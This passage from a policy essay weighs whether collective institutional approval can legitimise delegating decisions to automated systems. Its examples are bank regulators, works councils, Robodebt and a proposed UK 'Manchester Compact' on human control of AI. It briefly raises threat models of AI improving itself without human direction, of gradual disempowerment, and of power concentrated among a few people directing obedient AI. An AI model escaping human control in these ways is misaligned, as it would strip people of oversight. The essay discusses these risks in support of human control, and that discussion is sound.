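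### When the institution is captured or uninformed

Institutions can also approve things they don't understand. Engin and colleagues give the example of international banking rules under which banks disclosed their risk models to regulators. The regulators lacked the skill to check whether the models worked, which became obvious only in the 2008 financial crisis. A works council may have the same trouble. Eurofound's *Works councils oppose electronic surveillance*, an older report on Austria, found that employees and works councils did not fully use their strong legal rights over surveillance, often because they lacked expertise. In Germany, a works council's right to call in an expert addresses this problem if the council knows when to use it.

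An institution may also have the expertise and use its power badly. Australia's government ran an automated scheme, Robodebt, that demanded money from people who had received welfare payments. Officials gradually removed human review of the debt notices, and hundreds of thousands of the debts later turned out to be unlawful. As Engin and colleagues recount, it took a Royal Commission to establish who was responsible. The ministers belonged to an elected government, but that collective authority didn't protect the people who got the notices. Courts, journalists and the right to appeal still matter when an elected institution is meant to act for the public.

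These failures weaken the case for replacing individual consent with collective approval, but they do little to show that accumulated clicks can legitimize delegation. Members of parliament sometimes vote for treaties they haven't read, just as Ruth accepted terms without reading them. But an opposition party has a motive to read the treaty and tell voters what is wrong with it, and voters can remove the people who approved it. Normally no one plays the opposition's role for the permissions on one person's phone.

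Engin and colleagues would also reserve some public decisions for people, however well AI performs. These decisions involve fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible consequences or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. The researchers concede that software can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect, but argue that only a person can bear responsibility for such a decision. However, if software made fewer mistakes about whom to detain, insisting on a human decision would mean wrongly detaining more people. Requiring a human decision also achieves little if the responsible person always confirms the software's recommendation.

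### The British call for humans to keep control

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a much broader limit. On 30 November 2026 he called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, as the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

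An agreement like this, unlike user consent or national laws, could ease the competition between countries that drives gradual disempowerment, because governments could accept limits more easily if their rivals did too.

Much would depend on what "control" means. The German court's conditions are only an analogy here, but they suggest some questions negotiators would have to answer: which powers AI systems may hold, who may extend them, and how people could take them back. Negotiators would also have to say which humans keep control, because the concentration of power that Davidson describes, with a few people directing obedient AI, would still count as control by humans.

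The word "always" goes further than the German judges, who left an irrevocable transfer of sovereignty to a direct vote of the people. If a future majority wanted to hand some decisions permanently to AI, the compact would forbid it. That invites the same complaint that scholars made about the Lisbon judgment. The best reply is that a permanent transfer would also bind people who had no vote, including everyone born afterwards, and a majority can't consent for them.
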